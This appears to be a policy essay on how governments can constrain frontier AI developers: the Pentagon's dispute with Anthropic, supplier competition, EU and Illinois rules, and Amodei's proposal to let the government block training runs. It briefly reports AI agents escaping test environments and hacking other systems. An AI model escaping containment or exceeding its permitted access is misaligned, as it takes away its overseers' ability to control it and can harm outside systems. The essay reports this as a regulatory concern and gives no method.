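The Pentagon may not have escaped the limits entirely. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Amodei had dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in a message to his staff. Depending on whether OpenAI's limits are real, the Pentagon either punished Anthropic for terms similar to those it accepted from OpenAI or got from a competitor what Anthropic had refused.

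Competition among suppliers helps the government more than it helps the people the government might put under surveillance. Suppose each supplier has a 50% chance of refusing a certain use, independently of the others. If the government has only one supplier, the chance that the use is blocked is 50%. If it has four, all of them must refuse to block the use, and the chance falls to 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

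Real suppliers don't decide independently. The harsh treatment of Anthropic could make other suppliers less willing to refuse, while public support for Anthropic could make them more willing. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But the government needs only one willing supplier with a good enough model.

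### The same dispute with only one frontier model

If Anthropic had the only frontier model, its refusal would be much more powerful, because the Pentagon would have to accept the limits or fight with inferior AI. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. That was an exaggeration because the Pentagon had other suppliers, but it would be close to the truth if Anthropic were the only one.

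For that reason, the refusal would probably not last. Suppose Claude is worth 100 to the Pentagon, and the next best model is worth 90 if Claude has close rivals but only 20 if it has none. By losing Claude, the Pentagon would lose 10 in the first case and 80 in the second, so the government has eight times as much reason to force the company to give way when there are no close rivals.

Blacklisting the company would then be foolish, since it would mostly hurt the government. The obvious alternative would be the Defense Production Act, which the government could use to order the company to supply the model, and perhaps to train a version without the limits. If the government was unsure that the Act allowed this, it could ask Congress for a new law or take over the company.

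In April, the D.C. Circuit did not want to make the military keep an "unwanted vendor". If there were only one model, the court would instead have to decide whether the government could make an unwilling vendor stay. Judges who were reluctant to interfere with the military's choice of supplier during a war might be even more reluctant to leave it without one.

The company's employees could still resist by quitting, as OpenAI's employees threatened to do in 2023. But they would have no other frontier developer to join, and the government would have the weights. Anthropic's trust wouldn't be much help either, because its power to choose directors gives it no authority over a government order.

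If the government ran the only project, no outside company could refuse its demands. Limits on surveillance would depend on the law, the courts and anyone else with a vote in the project. Under MacAskill's plan for an international project, for example, the US would need other founders' consent to change the main rules for the model's behaviour, provided the treaty kept that condition. Americans would then depend partly on foreign governments to protect them from the US government.

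When there is only one model, its supplier is therefore much less likely to maintain a refusal, though a refusal it did maintain would be more effective. With several suppliers, a company can refuse and survive, but the use it objects to may go ahead anyway.

### Powers that need no ownership

The Pentagon acted as a customer, and its power came from deciding what it and its contractors could buy. Governments can also regulate models they neither own nor use. The European Union has the broadest such power now in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026).

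The Commission can keep a model out of a very large market or have it withdrawn, but it can't stop the developer from selling it elsewhere. It also has little power before a model reaches the market, because the EU's AI Act exempts research and testing up to that point. The EU's courts can review the Commission's decisions and cancel or reduce its fines.

That exemption may soon matter. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps within weeks, after agents from both companies had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law does not cover such tests because they are research. If they are right, a model can cause damage in Europe before the Commission has any power over it.

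The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European regulator who shared Anthropic's worries about autonomous weapons could not use this law to prevent such weapons.

Illinois has chosen a milder approach. Its law, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. An auditor can expose a broken promise but can't halt training or a release, and a yearly audit may describe models the developer has already replaced. Only the state could impose a penalty, and a developer could challenge its decisions in court.

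The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies have agreed under it to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Anthropic is one of the six, even though the Pentagon still calls it a risk. The safety teams can stop a model only if their managers let them. Nobody can sue a company for abandoning a voluntary promise to the president, though the government can pressure it in other ways. The administration had already used export controls to shut down one leading model.

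Companies can also submit models for testing by the National Security Agency under an executive order of 2 June, but this too is voluntary.

### Amodei's proposal to let the government block training

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed giving the US government a stronger power than any of these, the power to block a risky training run before the dangerous weights exist. Developers would also have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. They might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

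Acting this early can address two risks that a ban on sales does not. Once a developer has trained a model, someone can steal it or, as OpenAI's tests showed in July, it can escape from its test environment. But officials would have to judge the model before anyone could test it, relying on its size, its training methods and the behaviour of earlier models.

Amodei can consistently want this despite his experience with the Pentagon, because a regulator that could only say no could not order a version of Claude for mass surveillance.

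An administration that wanted Anthropic to drop its limits could still threaten to refuse approval for the company's next model, or could delay approval and cite safety. Anthropic might then have to choose between keeping its limits and staying at the frontier, which would be a worse threat than losing a $200 million contract.

Courts could check this power, but probably not fast enough. The D.C. Circuit ruled almost seven months after Hegseth's designation, even though it had agreed to expedite the case. A developer that waited that long to start training could fall far behind its competitors, even if it won. The definition of risk also matters a great deal, since a single broad verb in the 2018 law decided the case.

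The law could reduce these dangers by giving the decision to an agency that doesn't buy AI for the military, requiring it to publish its reasons, and setting a short deadline for an appeal. Approval could also be automatic if the agency missed its own deadline, though a slow agency might then let a dangerous run go ahead.

### Do such rules protect the largest developers?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that the leading companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. Those companies can more easily afford to comply. If audits and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but only about 0.05% for Anthropic at its 2026 rate.

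The usual reply is that lawmakers can exempt small companies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, applies its main duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The proposed waiting period would also fall hardest on whichever company was ahead, since it would have to delay using its much stronger model. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Their support could reflect either sincere worry or a shared interest in slowing down newcomers.

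The reply works well for audits but less well for approval of training runs. A challenger has to train a frontier model to catch up, and it would need permission to do so while the incumbents kept selling models they had already trained. It might also have no record of safe behaviour to show the regulator. Published technical criteria would help a challenger more than an exemption based on revenue, because the challenger could find out in advance what it had to do.

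In making his charge, Sacks also assumes that the regulator would favour the incumbents. The Pentagon dispute suggests that officials may instead favour some incumbents over others. Officials who could block training could hurt a newcomer, but they could also remove one of the three leading developers. The other two would then have fewer competitors and a good reason not to oppose the government.
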